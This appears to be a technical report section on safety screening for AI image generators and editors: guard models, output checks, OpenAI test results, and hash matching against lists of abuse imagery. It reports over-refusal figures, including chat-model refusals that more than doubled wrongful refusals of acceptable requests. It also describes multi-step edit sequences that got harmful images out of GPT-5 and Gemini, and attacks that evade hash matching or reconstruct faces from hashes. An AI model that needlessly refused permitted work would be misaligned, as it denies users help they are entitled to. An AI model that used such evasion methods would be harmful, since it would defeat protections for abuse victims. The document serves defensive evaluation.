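On UnsafeBench, the F1 score rose from 0.42 for the original model to 0.67 after the first stage and 0.72 after the second. Scores were again highest for sexual content, at 0.89, and lowest for hate, at 0.51.

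Piao and colleagues also used pairs of pictures from before and after an edit. They had Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image remove only the harmful detail from an unsafe picture, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Everything else stayed nearly the same, so a guard could not rely on general appearance to judge them. Their test, SafeEditBench, used 62 such pairs. People labelled every picture under five policies, from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited even a kiss.

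They trained a variant of the guard on further pairs, which raised its average score on SafeEditBench from 0.456 to 0.494. But the original Qwen2.5-VL, with no safety training, scored 0.487, and a difference of 0.007 on such a small test doesn't mean much. The edited pairs improved the guard's training, but the resulting guard still didn't reliably follow unfamiliar policies. The 0.72 on UnsafeBench came from a different variant, which did not train on the pairs.

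To train the *SafeVision* guard, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected unsafe pictures from the web and kept only those that four vision-language models all assigned to the same harmful category. They then trained the guard in rounds. After each round, GPT-4o examined the guard's mistakes and updated the policy if a category was missing, and several models voted again on which training pictures to keep. The guard's vote counted for more as the guard improved.

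A later stage gives more weight to the verdict than to the explanation that accompanies it:

loss = Σ M_t · L_t / Σ M_t

L_t is the ordinary training error for each piece of text in the guard's answer, and M_t is the weight given to that error. Words that state the verdict get a larger weight, so a wrong verdict adds more to the total error than a clumsy explanation does. Raising this weight improved accuracy up to a point, beyond which training put too little emphasis on the rest of the answer and the guard did worse.

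Xu and colleagues compared the accuracy of their guard with that of GPT-4o on four collections:

| Test collection | SafeVision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T, made by the SafeVision researchers | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| VisionHarm-C, made by the SafeVision researchers | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| UnsafeBench | 71.4% | 70.3% |

SafeVision did best on its developers' own collections. They had filtered the first of these in the same way as the training data, removing pictures that the four models disagreed about. On UnsafeBench, SafeVision was only about one percentage point ahead of GPT-4o. Its clearest advantage was speed, since it took about 0.3 seconds per picture and GPT-4o took 5. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, an edit took about 6 seconds on Google's editor and 18 on OpenAI's, so a guard of this kind would add little to the wait.

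Joint screening requires a guard that can reach different verdicts on the same picture, and accuracy on a fixed set of labels does not show whether it can. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 2,000 cases that use only 265 pictures. Nearly every picture is acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching picture, while a family policy would prohibit it.

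Their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same picture but opposite correct answers. A guard gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. A guard that never changes its verdict within a pair scores zero, while tossing a coin for each answer would score about 25.

| System | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL, trained only with rewards | 53.4% | 4.0 |
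| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger version | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | not given |

Piao and colleagues' guard therefore gave the same answer under both policies in most cases, even though its training was meant to make it adapt. Song and colleagues got a much better result by training their guard on matched pairs with the same picture and two different policies. The extra training error for each pair is

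L_pair = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

Here s is the guard's score for "unsafe", q⁺ is the picture with a policy that prohibits it, and q⁻ is the same picture with a policy that allows it. The error falls to zero only when the score for q⁺ exceeds the score for q⁻ by at least the margin m. The guard can't achieve this from the picture alone, because the picture is the same in both cases. When the researchers removed this term, the guard's average F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

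The larger PolicyShiftGuard was right 86.3% of the time on policies like those it had trained on, but only 69.9% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

The same training method could suit an image editor. Developers could pair one unsafe picture with two instructions, one to blur the victim and one to make the wound clearer, and train the guard to score the second request higher. Song and colleagues did not try this, and their benchmark covers only pictures paired with written policies. The guard would also need examples where the instruction should make no difference. For a CSAM photograph, "improve the quality" and "blur the face" should both lead to a refusal.

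## Screening the finished picture

An output check examines a new picture before the service shows it to the user. The service spends compute even on pictures it discards, but it does not have to predict what the model will draw. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeEditor* that people also judge a picture's safety only after seeing it. How suspicious a request looks does not reliably show whether the resulting picture is safe to deliver.

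### Harm that appears only in the result

An image model fills in details that the prompt doesn't specify. In one example from Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a nude figure from a prompt that did not mention nudity. A text filter would have had little reason to block that prompt. An image editor fills in details in a similar way when a user asks it to extend a cropped photograph beyond its edges.

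Harm can also build up over several edits. Lee and colleagues wrote sequences of four requests, each harmless by itself, in which the first created a picture and the other three changed it. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 31.3% of these sequences and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in 53.9%. Screening the output covers the combined effect of the edits, which screening only the latest instruction can't do. But both services had blocking systems around their models, so harm visible in the output can still get through.

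OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much an image check adds to a prompt check. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and by consensus 685 were violations. The prompt check would have stopped 529 of these, and the image check another 129.

Checking the output provides much less new information when it is a near-copy, because the upload already showed the same content. The main exception is a dark or blurred photograph that the editor brightens or sharpens, making its content easier to detect in the output than in the upload.

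### What the finished picture no longer shows

The output does not reliably show whether the scene was real. Forensic detectors give conflicting results on redrawn photographs, and a person may not be able to tell either. Some rules therefore cannot be enforced from the output alone. For example, when OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it allowed users to request a new photorealistic picture of a child but not to upload one and edit it. The two results might look alike, although only the edited upload broke the rule.

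OpenAI therefore enforced the rule at the upload, with a classifier that looked for photorealistic adults and children. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children in a test of nearly 4,000 pictures, and 80% of the pictures it labelled as showing a photorealistic child did show one. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children.

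The output check may also fail to identify the person in the picture. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial filter, on 100 facial deepfakes and versions refined by several image-improvement systems. The filter gave the vast majority a severity of zero in every category, and the few exceptions were weak signals of violence. This is unsurprising, because the filter looks for content such as violence and sexual material, and a deepfake portrait may contain neither and still do harm by using a particular person's face without permission.

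An exact match with the original file is gone too, although a comparison that tolerates small changes may still work.

The service still has the upload and the instruction, and it can give both to the output check.

### How many harmful pictures output checks catch

Safety classifiers differ widely in how often they match human judgement. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

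Harm that depends on how things combine is harder to detect. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compiled 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but can suggest something harmful together, such as a syringe and white powder. They ran six image filters on pictures of these pairs. The best filter, Q16, flagged 52.9% of the pictures, and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged none. Such filters mostly check for nudity, gore or hate symbols, which these pictures usually lack.

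Some pictures, such as fake records, misleading medical posters and diagrams of dangerous procedures, are harmful because of what people can do with them. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 500 such pictures from current image generators and 200 harmless pictures in the same formats.

| Detector | What it received | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
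|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | Picture | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate questions | Picture | 90.8% | 0% |

Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful pictures when it also received the prompt. That is a good reason to include the user's instruction in an output check, although a bland request to improve a photograph would help little.

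Zhu and colleagues got the best result with their own method. They defined five ways a picture can support harm, such as fabricating evidence or helping someone carry out a dangerous act. For each, the model checks whether the picture has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantial and whether the visual design supports it. It also checks for a harmless context, such as a warning. A picture counts as unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one kind of harm and no such context applies.

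A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0% in this test may still make false alarms. The test used only 200 harmless pictures, and a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless pictures would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether prompts or pictures are easier to screen. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), two prompt filters did better than two image filters. One of the image filters detected pornography well but was weaker on other content, and no filter in the comparison was designed to find copyright problems. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image check caught 87.3% of the violating pictures and the prompt check caught 77.2%. The test sets differed, but a likely reason for the conflicting results is that OpenAI's image check is a reasoning model, while the older image filters were small classifiers.

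### OpenAI's results from GPT-4o to ChatGPT Images 2.5

GPT-4o's safeguards worked at three points. The chat model could decline to start the image tool, a second layer could block the text or uploaded picture, and a third could block the output. OpenAI screened outputs with CSAM classifiers and a reasoning model trained on its content rules.

OpenAI tested the system with and without refusals by the chat model. It measured the share of test cases in which the system did not produce prohibited content and the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse.

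| Test | No prohibited output, without chat refusals | No prohibited output, with chat refusals | Acceptable requests not refused, without chat refusals | Acceptable requests not refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automatically generated conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Text prompts modelled on real use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

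In the outside testers' conversations, chat refusals reduced prohibited outputs from 45 to 29 per 1,000 cases but raised wrong refusals from 59 to 144 per 1,000 acceptable requests. The trade-off was worst for violent, abusive and hateful pictures, where the score for allowing acceptable requests fell from 0.917 to 0.795. In prompts modelled on real use, chat refusals had little effect on either rate. A test full of provocative requests can therefore exaggerate how often an extra layer will wrongly refuse ordinary users' requests.

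These scores do not isolate the output check, because OpenAI always tested it together with the block on inputs.

The September 2026 system for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has a similar structure. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. The service then screens the uploads and prompts, separately and together. The reasoning model that checks these inputs also checks the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. The test covered two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with ChatGPT Images 2.0 for comparison. The table shows how often the user would have seen an unsafe picture.

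| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture and the safeguards blocked another 21.9%. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the safeguards stopped about 95% of unsafe results.

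None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. In the sexual category, for example, the percentages fit one unsafe picture out of 193 for Sunburst and four out of 193 for the older system, though OpenAI does not state the number of prompts. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. In the case most favourable to Sunburst, the older system failed on three prompts that Sunburst handled safely, and the reverse never happened. Even then, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, far above the usual 5% limit.

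OpenAI does not report separate results for uploaded pictures or near-copies. Its "other" category includes image-based requests, but it also includes religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards. The low rate for sexual content is encouraging, but it does not show how the system would respond to a request to sharpen an existing intimate photograph. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts.

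### How often filters reject harmless pictures

The ChatGPT Images 2.5 results do not include a rate of over-refusal. Zhang, Luo and colleagues compared two input filters and two output filters for over-refusal, measured as the share of safe pictures each filter would have rejected. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and had GPT-4o label them. The prompts came from three collections: I2P, whose prompts often produce inappropriate pictures; SneakyPrompt, whose prompts are sexual; and OVERT, whose prompts mostly sound harmful but are not.

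| Method | Where it works | I2P | SneakyPrompt | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentGuard | Input | 29.3% | 24.7% | 16.8% |
| GuardT2I | Input | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| LLaVAGuard | Output | 16.9% | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| ImageGuard | Output | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| SafeEditor | Output | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |

The position of the filter does not explain these results. GuardT2I and LatentGuard both screen the prompt, yet LatentGuard rejected 20 to 38 times as many safe pictures. The comparison also leaves out how many unsafe pictures each filter caught, so GuardT2I's low rate could mean that it lets most things through. It is also somewhat unfair to input filters, because blocking a harmful prompt counts as a mistake if the prompt happens to produce a harmless picture.

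SafeEditor, the researchers' own system, tries to repair an unsafe picture instead of rejecting it. It describes the problem, makes a small change and checks the new version. In one example, it replaced the blood in a picture of a tennis player with splashes of water. A picture counts as rejected only if SafeEditor does not accept it after three rounds, which helps explain the low rates. In a separate test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of safe pictures rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.

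All of these results are for text-to-image generation, with no uploaded photograph. Repair might be appropriate when an editor has added unwanted gore to a harmless picture, but it would be the wrong response to a near-copy of an abuse photograph.

### When two checks miss the same picture

A service that checks both the upload and the output gets two chances to stop a near-copy. The value of the second chance depends on how often the two checks make the same mistake. For two checks A and B, the share of prohibited pictures that get past both is

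P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose an upload check and an output check each miss 10% of prohibited pictures. If their errors are independent, the output check also misses 10% of the pictures that the upload check missed. But a near-copy shows the same people in the same scene, so whatever caused the upload check to miss the original may also cause the output check to miss the copy. The output check might then miss, say, 80% of the pictures that got past the upload check instead of 10%.

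| For every 1,000 prohibited uploads | Missed by the upload check | Also missed by the output check | Share that reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Shared errors, near-copies | 100 | 80 | 8% |

Each check still misses 10% overall in both cases. A company that measured them separately and multiplied the miss rates would expect 10 failures and get 80. If the two checks always made the same mistakes, the second would catch nothing the first missed, and 100 would get through.

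Shared errors also mean that a second check wrongly blocks fewer additional harmless pictures. Suppose each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures. The service would wrongly block almost 2% of them if the errors were independent. If the output check flagged 80% of the harmless pictures that the upload check had flagged, the total would be 1.2%.

OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 provides real figures for a prompt check and an image check. The counts follow from the totals that OpenAI published for the 685 violating pictures:

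| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 |

If the errors had been independent, about 20 pictures would have got past both checks. The actual number was 27, or 3.9%. In the model's "thinking" mode, which reasons before drawing, both checks missed 58 of 464 violating pictures, compared with 56 expected from independent errors. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined a text filter with Q16, the pair missed 7.9% of the unsafe pictures, close to the 8.0% expected from independent errors. But judging from their published scores, the pair also wrongly flagged about 35% of safe pictures, nearly all because of the text filter.

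These pairs did well because one check covered text and the other covered a picture. When the output is a near-copy of the upload, the text may contain nothing to flag, so the result depends on checks of two almost identical pictures. In OpenAI's current system, the same reasoning model performs both checks.

Several differences between the checks could reduce the 80% in the hypothetical case:

- **Different information.** The output check can receive the upload, the instruction and the earlier picture check's score. It could then look more closely at a picture that narrowly passed.
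- **Different models and training data.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Highly accurate models also tend to share errors, so buying the two best classifiers may not be the best way to get a diverse pair.
- **Different questions.** One check could look for nudity and the other could estimate age or look for signs of abuse. The service would need to decide which combinations of answers justify a block.

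A second check bought from another company is not necessarily independent of the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI-written software, points out that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. It cites research in which combining different models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. Image classifiers may behave differently, but they also often share training data or an encoder such as CLIP.

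Redrawing the picture may remove some causes of error in the upload check. If the check failed because of faint patterns in the pixels, the editor may have erased them, and even the same model could then judge the output correctly. But a 16-year-old who looks 19 in the upload will usually still look 19 in the output.

Developers who combine detectors often accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer prohibited pictures. *MONET* (2026), a collection of training pictures, used two public nudity detectors and one of its own, and removed the 1.19 million pictures that at least one of them flagged. Losing some harmless pictures matters little in a training collection, but in an editor each false alarm means refusing a harmless request.

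The most direct way to measure how much a second check adds is to run both checks on the same prohibited pictures and their near-copies, then count the pictures that both miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) lists this "double-fault rate" among the standard measures of diversity. A company could measure it for adult nudity or graphic violence, but US legal restrictions on testing AI models with abuse material are an obstacle to measuring it for CSAM.

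## Comparing pictures with the input and with lists of known images

A classifier has to judge what a picture shows, and it may misjudge a photograph and its near-copy in the same way. A similarity check only has to recognise a picture that somebody has already decided is prohibited. But it has to match a photograph with its near-copy despite small differences, without also matching different pictures.

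### From a picture to a row of bits

*MONET*, the collection of training pictures that also used several nudity filters, removed duplicates with a common perceptual hash called pHash. The software works in five steps:

1. It converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail, and gives the strength of each.
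3. It keeps the 64 numbers for the broadest patterns and discards the rest.
4. It writes a 1 for each number above the median of the 64 and a 0 for each of the others.
5. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their bits differ. This count is the *Hamming distance*.

Two pictures match if the distance between them is no greater than a cut-off the service chooses. In *MONET*'s examples, groups of pictures at distances of 2 and 4 were copies of one image that differed only in things like compression, resolution or colour grading.

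The hash discards the fine detail that an autoencoder changes most. A near-copy should therefore have almost the same hash as the original if the editor preserves the layout and the broad areas of light and dark. The hash is less reliable when the content moves within the frame, because the wave patterns line up differently.

PDQ, published by Meta, is a larger hash of the same type. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), it starts from a 64 by 64 picture and keeps 256 bits, along with a quality score. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, is the best-known hash for finding abuse imagery. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) explains that PhotoDNA hashes consist of numbers from 0 to 255 instead of single bits.

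### Why unrelated pictures can match

If the bits of a hash behaved like coin flips, false matches would be extremely rare. Two random 64-bit hashes would differ in 64 × ½ = 32 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4. A distance of 1 would be almost eight standard deviations below the average. The exact probability of a distance of 0 or 1 is

(1 + 64) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸

*MONET* started from a merged pool of about 120 million pictures, which form about 7 × 10¹⁵ pairs. If the bits were random, probably none of these pairs would be at a distance of 0 or 1 (the expected number is about 0.025).

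Yet *MONET* shows several groups of unrelated pictures at distance 1. In one group, a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug each appear as a small object on a plain background. Another has a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card, each centred on white. The paper gives these as examples and does not report how common such groups are.

The calculation fails because real pictures are not random. Many photographs have a plain background with something in the middle, and that layout largely determines the broad wave patterns. Suppose two unrelated pictures have such similar layouts that each bit agrees with probability 95% instead of 50%. Even if the bits are otherwise independent, the probability of a distance of 0 or 1 is

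0.95⁶⁴ + 64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶³ ≈ 0.16

The chance of a false match for this pair is about one in six. A false-match rate calculated from random bits can therefore be far too low, so a service needs to measure the rate on real pictures like those its users upload.

### Fingerprints from neural networks

A *deep hash* uses a neural network to select which features of a picture to compare. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DinoHash, built from DINOv2, an earlier version of the vision model behind some of the newer forensic detectors. The network turns a picture into 768 numbers, and a statistical method reduces these to 96 that are uncorrelated across the training pictures. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0.

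Singhi and colleagues calculate the false-match rate by assuming that the 96 bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Removing correlations makes this assumption more reasonable, but pictures with similar subjects or layouts can still share many bits.

Copy-detection models usually keep the whole embedding instead of reducing it to bits. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) is trained to give a picture and its altered copies similar embeddings. *MONET* used it as a second pass after pHash and treated two pictures as copies if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.75. In the SSCD developers' own test, 90% of the matches at that cut-off were correct. The second pass removed another 5.22 million pictures, including many copies altered in ways that pHash handles badly.

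SSCD makes different mistakes from pHash. It gave two bar charts made from the same template a similarity of 0.92, although their data and titles had nothing in common, while pHash correctly put them 20 bits apart. But both wrongly rated two pictures as close when they showed the same portrait with different quotations. SSCD gave that pair a similarity of 0.91, and pHash gave it a distance of only 4 bits. This error matters for political or extremist posters, because a critic may reuse the portrait from a piece of propaganda and replace the words.

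### The lists and what a match means

Four organisations run the best-known lists. NCMEC in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, maintain hash lists of child abuse imagery. StopNCII.org serves adults who want to stop the spread of their intimate pictures. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, lets its members share hashes of terrorist material.

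NCMEC's analysts review every file on its main list, but they can't confirm what a picture reported through its removal service, Take It Down, shows, because NCMEC never receives the picture. To keep it private, the software computes a hash on the person's own device and sends only the hash. Hawkes and colleagues inspected the website's code and found that it uses PDQ. StopNCII.org also creates its hashes on the user's device. A company that finds a match with a hash from either service therefore has more reason to look at the picture itself before acting against the person who uploaded it.

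Hashes themselves need protection, because Hawkes and colleagues trained a generative model that could reconstruct recognisable facial features from PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes.

### Three comparisons in an image editor

**The upload against a list.** This comparison can stop a known picture before the editor produces anything, whatever the instruction is.

If the upload check works, comparing the output with a list of known images rarely finds a near-copy that the upload check missed. It can help when the upload was an unusual version of a listed picture and the editor produced something closer to the listed one. The comparison also matters outside the editor, because someone may make a near-copy with a downloaded model and post it on a platform that checks hashes.

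The service should run this comparison before it adds an invisible watermark, because the watermark can change the hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues added a watermark called TrustMark to otherwise unchanged pictures and compared them with the originals. PDQ failed to match 0.3% of them, SSCD failed to match 17.7%, and the ISCC Image-Code, a hash that is part of an international standard, failed to match 62.0%.

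The service can compare an output with its own input to measure how much the editor changed. It has both files, so it doesn't need a list of known images and can make this comparison even for a photograph nobody has seen before.

Measuring how similar an output is to its input is useful when another check has already flagged the upload. If a reviewer confirms that an upload is an intimate picture shared without consent, and the output is nearly identical, the service can flag the output too, even if a classifier scores it slightly lower than the original. Without an earlier flag, high similarity doesn't show whether the content is acceptable, since a brightened holiday photograph and a brightened abuse photograph could both be 98% similar to their inputs.

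High similarity also doesn't prove that the harmful part is still there. If a user asks the editor to blur a victim's face in a picture of an attack, most of the picture stays the same, and a hash of its broad layout may not change. An editor can also add prohibited content to a small area of a harmless picture. A single similarity score for the whole picture would be about the same for both edits.

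A map of the changes provides more information. Kazempourradi and colleagues edited known areas of 500 product photographs, aligned each edited picture with the original and marked the pixels that differed. A simple comparison of blurred pixels found the edited area with an F1 score of 0.75. The score was 0.93 for replaced text but 0.56 when a neural network had filled in the area, because a good fill on a plain background changes few pixels.

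Image editors make comparison harder because they often slightly change the picture outside the edited area too. A service would need a cut-off that ignores these changes but still detects a small change to a face. It might do better to check specific features, such as whether the same person is still recognisable, than to rely on pixels alone.

### Match rates for ordinary changes

The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues is especially useful because it reports match rates at fixed false-match rates. It was designed for recovering lost C2PA records, but the basic task is the same as checking pictures against a list of prohibited ones. The researchers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs and changed 2,000 of them in 35 ways each, including compression, resizing, cropping, colour adjustment and added text.

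Each method's cut-off was set using real pictures that were not in the registry. At the main setting, about one in 10 million comparisons between an unlisted picture and a listed one should produce a false match. A changed picture counted as detected only if the correct original was the best match and its score passed the cut-off.

| Method | Type | Correct original ranked first | Detected at a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million comparisons |
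|---|---|---|---|
| pHash, 64 bits | Simple hash | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| PDQ | Simple hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| DINOHash, 96 bits | Deep hash | 76.9% | 23.7% |
| DINOv2-B | General embedding | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD (smaller version) | Copy detection | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | Copy detection | 91.9% | 75.5% |

The 96-bit deep hash ranked the correct original first much more often than PDQ did, but it detected fewer than half as many pictures when the cut-off had to exclude false matches. A method that is good at finding the most similar picture in a collection can therefore be a poor basis for automatic blocking.

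The averages also depend on which changes were tested. Every method handled compression, resizing and changes of brightness or colour almost perfectly, but the simple hashes lost most of their matches when the content moved within the frame. A faithful near-copy usually keeps its framing and differs mainly in fine detail, brightness and contrast, so PDQ could do much better on near-copies than its 49.5% average.

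This is still an inference, because the benchmark did not include whole pictures redrawn by a diffusion model. In its closest test, between 1% and 25% of each picture's area was edited. Across 6,000 such edits, SSCD ranked the correct original first 97.9% of the time and PDQ 74.6%. With a cut-off that let about 1% of unlisted pictures match something, SSCD detected 99% of the pictures with the smallest edits but only 33% of those with a quarter of the area changed. Copy detection may therefore recognise a near-copy but miss an abuse picture that an offender has altered heavily.

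Kazempourradi and colleagues left PhotoDNA out of the benchmark because its licence allows only child-safety uses. The benchmark also gives no rate for PDQ on the kind of output an image editor returns.

### How a long list multiplies false matches

The false-match rate for one comparison can look negligible until the service compares an upload with a whole list. If the list has N entries and the average false-match rate per comparison is p, the expected number of false matches for a harmless upload is

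expected false matches = N × p

At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, checking harmless uploads against the benchmark's 98,985 pictures would produce about one false match per 100 uploads. In the test, PDQ wrongly matched 267 of 26,820 unlisted pictures (1.0%).

NCMEC's list has more than 12.1 million hashes. If all of them were perceptual hashes of pictures, the same rate would give an average of 1.2 false matches per harmless upload. Most uploads could still have none, because false matches tend to cluster on pictures with common layouts. To keep the average down to one false match per million uploads, the service would need a rate of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per comparison, far below the smallest rate the benchmark could measure, which was 10⁻⁸.

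A second comparison could remove some of the false matches. The researchers checked whether small details, such as corners and edges, lined up between each picture and the best match PDQ found for it. In one version, false matches fell from 267 to 134, while detection fell only from 49.5% to 48.1%. However, the check requires the original picture. Companies that use an abuse-imagery list normally receive only the hashes, so someone who may lawfully hold the original would have to run the check.

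Similar pictures in the registry affected detection even more than the choice of method did. The product catalogue contained many near-identical photographs, such as the same design on different phone cases, and the main results exclude most of them. When the researchers kept them in and treated them as different pictures, the cut-offs had to be much stricter, and detection fell to 21.4% for PDQ and 21.7% for SSCD.

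Abuse imagery and propaganda also come in series. If a list contains one frame from a recording of abuse, a match with the next frame is useful, because both show the same crime. With propaganda, a match with a similar picture may be unwanted, because that picture may be a news outlet's version of the original. The organisation that runs a list therefore has to decide whether a match should mean "the same picture" or "a picture from the same source", and set the cut-off accordingly.

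### Tracing an edited picture to its original

*Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to testing matches after generative editing. Given a picture that a diffusion model has altered according to a text prompt, the task is to find the original in a collection. Wang and colleagues were concerned about misinformation, copyright infringement and attempts to avoid content tracing.

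Developers can train a copy-detection model on pairs of original and edited pictures, but the model may learn patterns specific to the editing tool that produced those pairs and do worse with other tools.

Wang and colleagues instead start with the latent that a diffusion model's encoder produces. They train a linear transformation, which multiplies the latent by a table of numbers, to place an edited picture close to its original and keep different pictures apart. To trace a picture, the software transforms its latent in the same way and ranks the candidate originals by similarity. A transformation learned with one diffusion model also worked on pictures from others, even when their autoencoders had a different design.

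The method beat similarity-based methods by 31.6% in mean average precision (mAP). If each edited picture has exactly one original, the measure is

mAP = average of 1 / r

where r is the rank of the correct original in the results. A picture whose original comes first contributes 1, and one whose original comes fourth contributes 0.25.

The large improvement shows that ordinary copy detection can fail to match a picture to its original after generative editing, and that a specialised method can find many of the missed matches. But mAP measures only ranking, not how often the method would wrongly match an innocent picture whose original is not in the collection, which is the most serious error when a match could lead to a police report.

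The method is also hard to apply to abuse imagery because existing lists contain hashes such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, and software can't calculate a latent from a hash. The organisations that hold the originals would have to process them again and share a new kind of fingerprint. An untransformed latent would be unsuitable because a decoder can turn it back into the picture.

### Deliberate attempts to avoid a match

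An attacker, unlike an ordinary editor, may search for a change that people hardly notice but that moves a picture's hash past the cut-off. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight deep hashes against such attacks in *Double Down on Defense* and developed a two-part defence called DualShield.

In the first part, the software compares the two pictures many times instead of once, adding different random noise to both each time, and takes the majority result. An attacker then has to defeat the comparison for a range of slightly different pictures. The second part makes small changes to a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably.

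| Defence | Successful evasion, attacker knows the whole system | Successful evasion, attacker lacks internal access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated noisy comparisons | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Repeated comparisons and changes before publication | 11.8% | 1.3% |

The figures are averages over the eight hashes and three sizes of change. The best results require control over the picture before it is published, which is realistic for a news agency or a professional photographer. For an abuse photograph that is already circulating, only the repeated comparisons could be used, and they barely reduced the success of attackers without internal access.

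The average also looks slightly better than it should because it includes C-PDQ, one of the eight hashes. DualShield stopped every attack on C-PDQ, but in this test C-PDQ matched 100% of unrelated pictures, so it couldn't tell pictures apart. Without C-PDQ, the average in the bottom row for a fully informed attacker would be 13.5%. Despite their names, C-PDQ and C-PDNA, another of the eight, are separately trained neural hashes, so their results don't apply to PDQ or PhotoDNA.

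The added protection can also make a hash miss more matches after ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping. With both parts of DualShield, SSCD's rate of such misses rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. The rate stayed below 4% for five of the other hashes.

DualShield comes with a mathematical guarantee for small changes. No change to the uploaded picture smaller than a certain distance R can turn a match into a non-match:

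R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that produce a match. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

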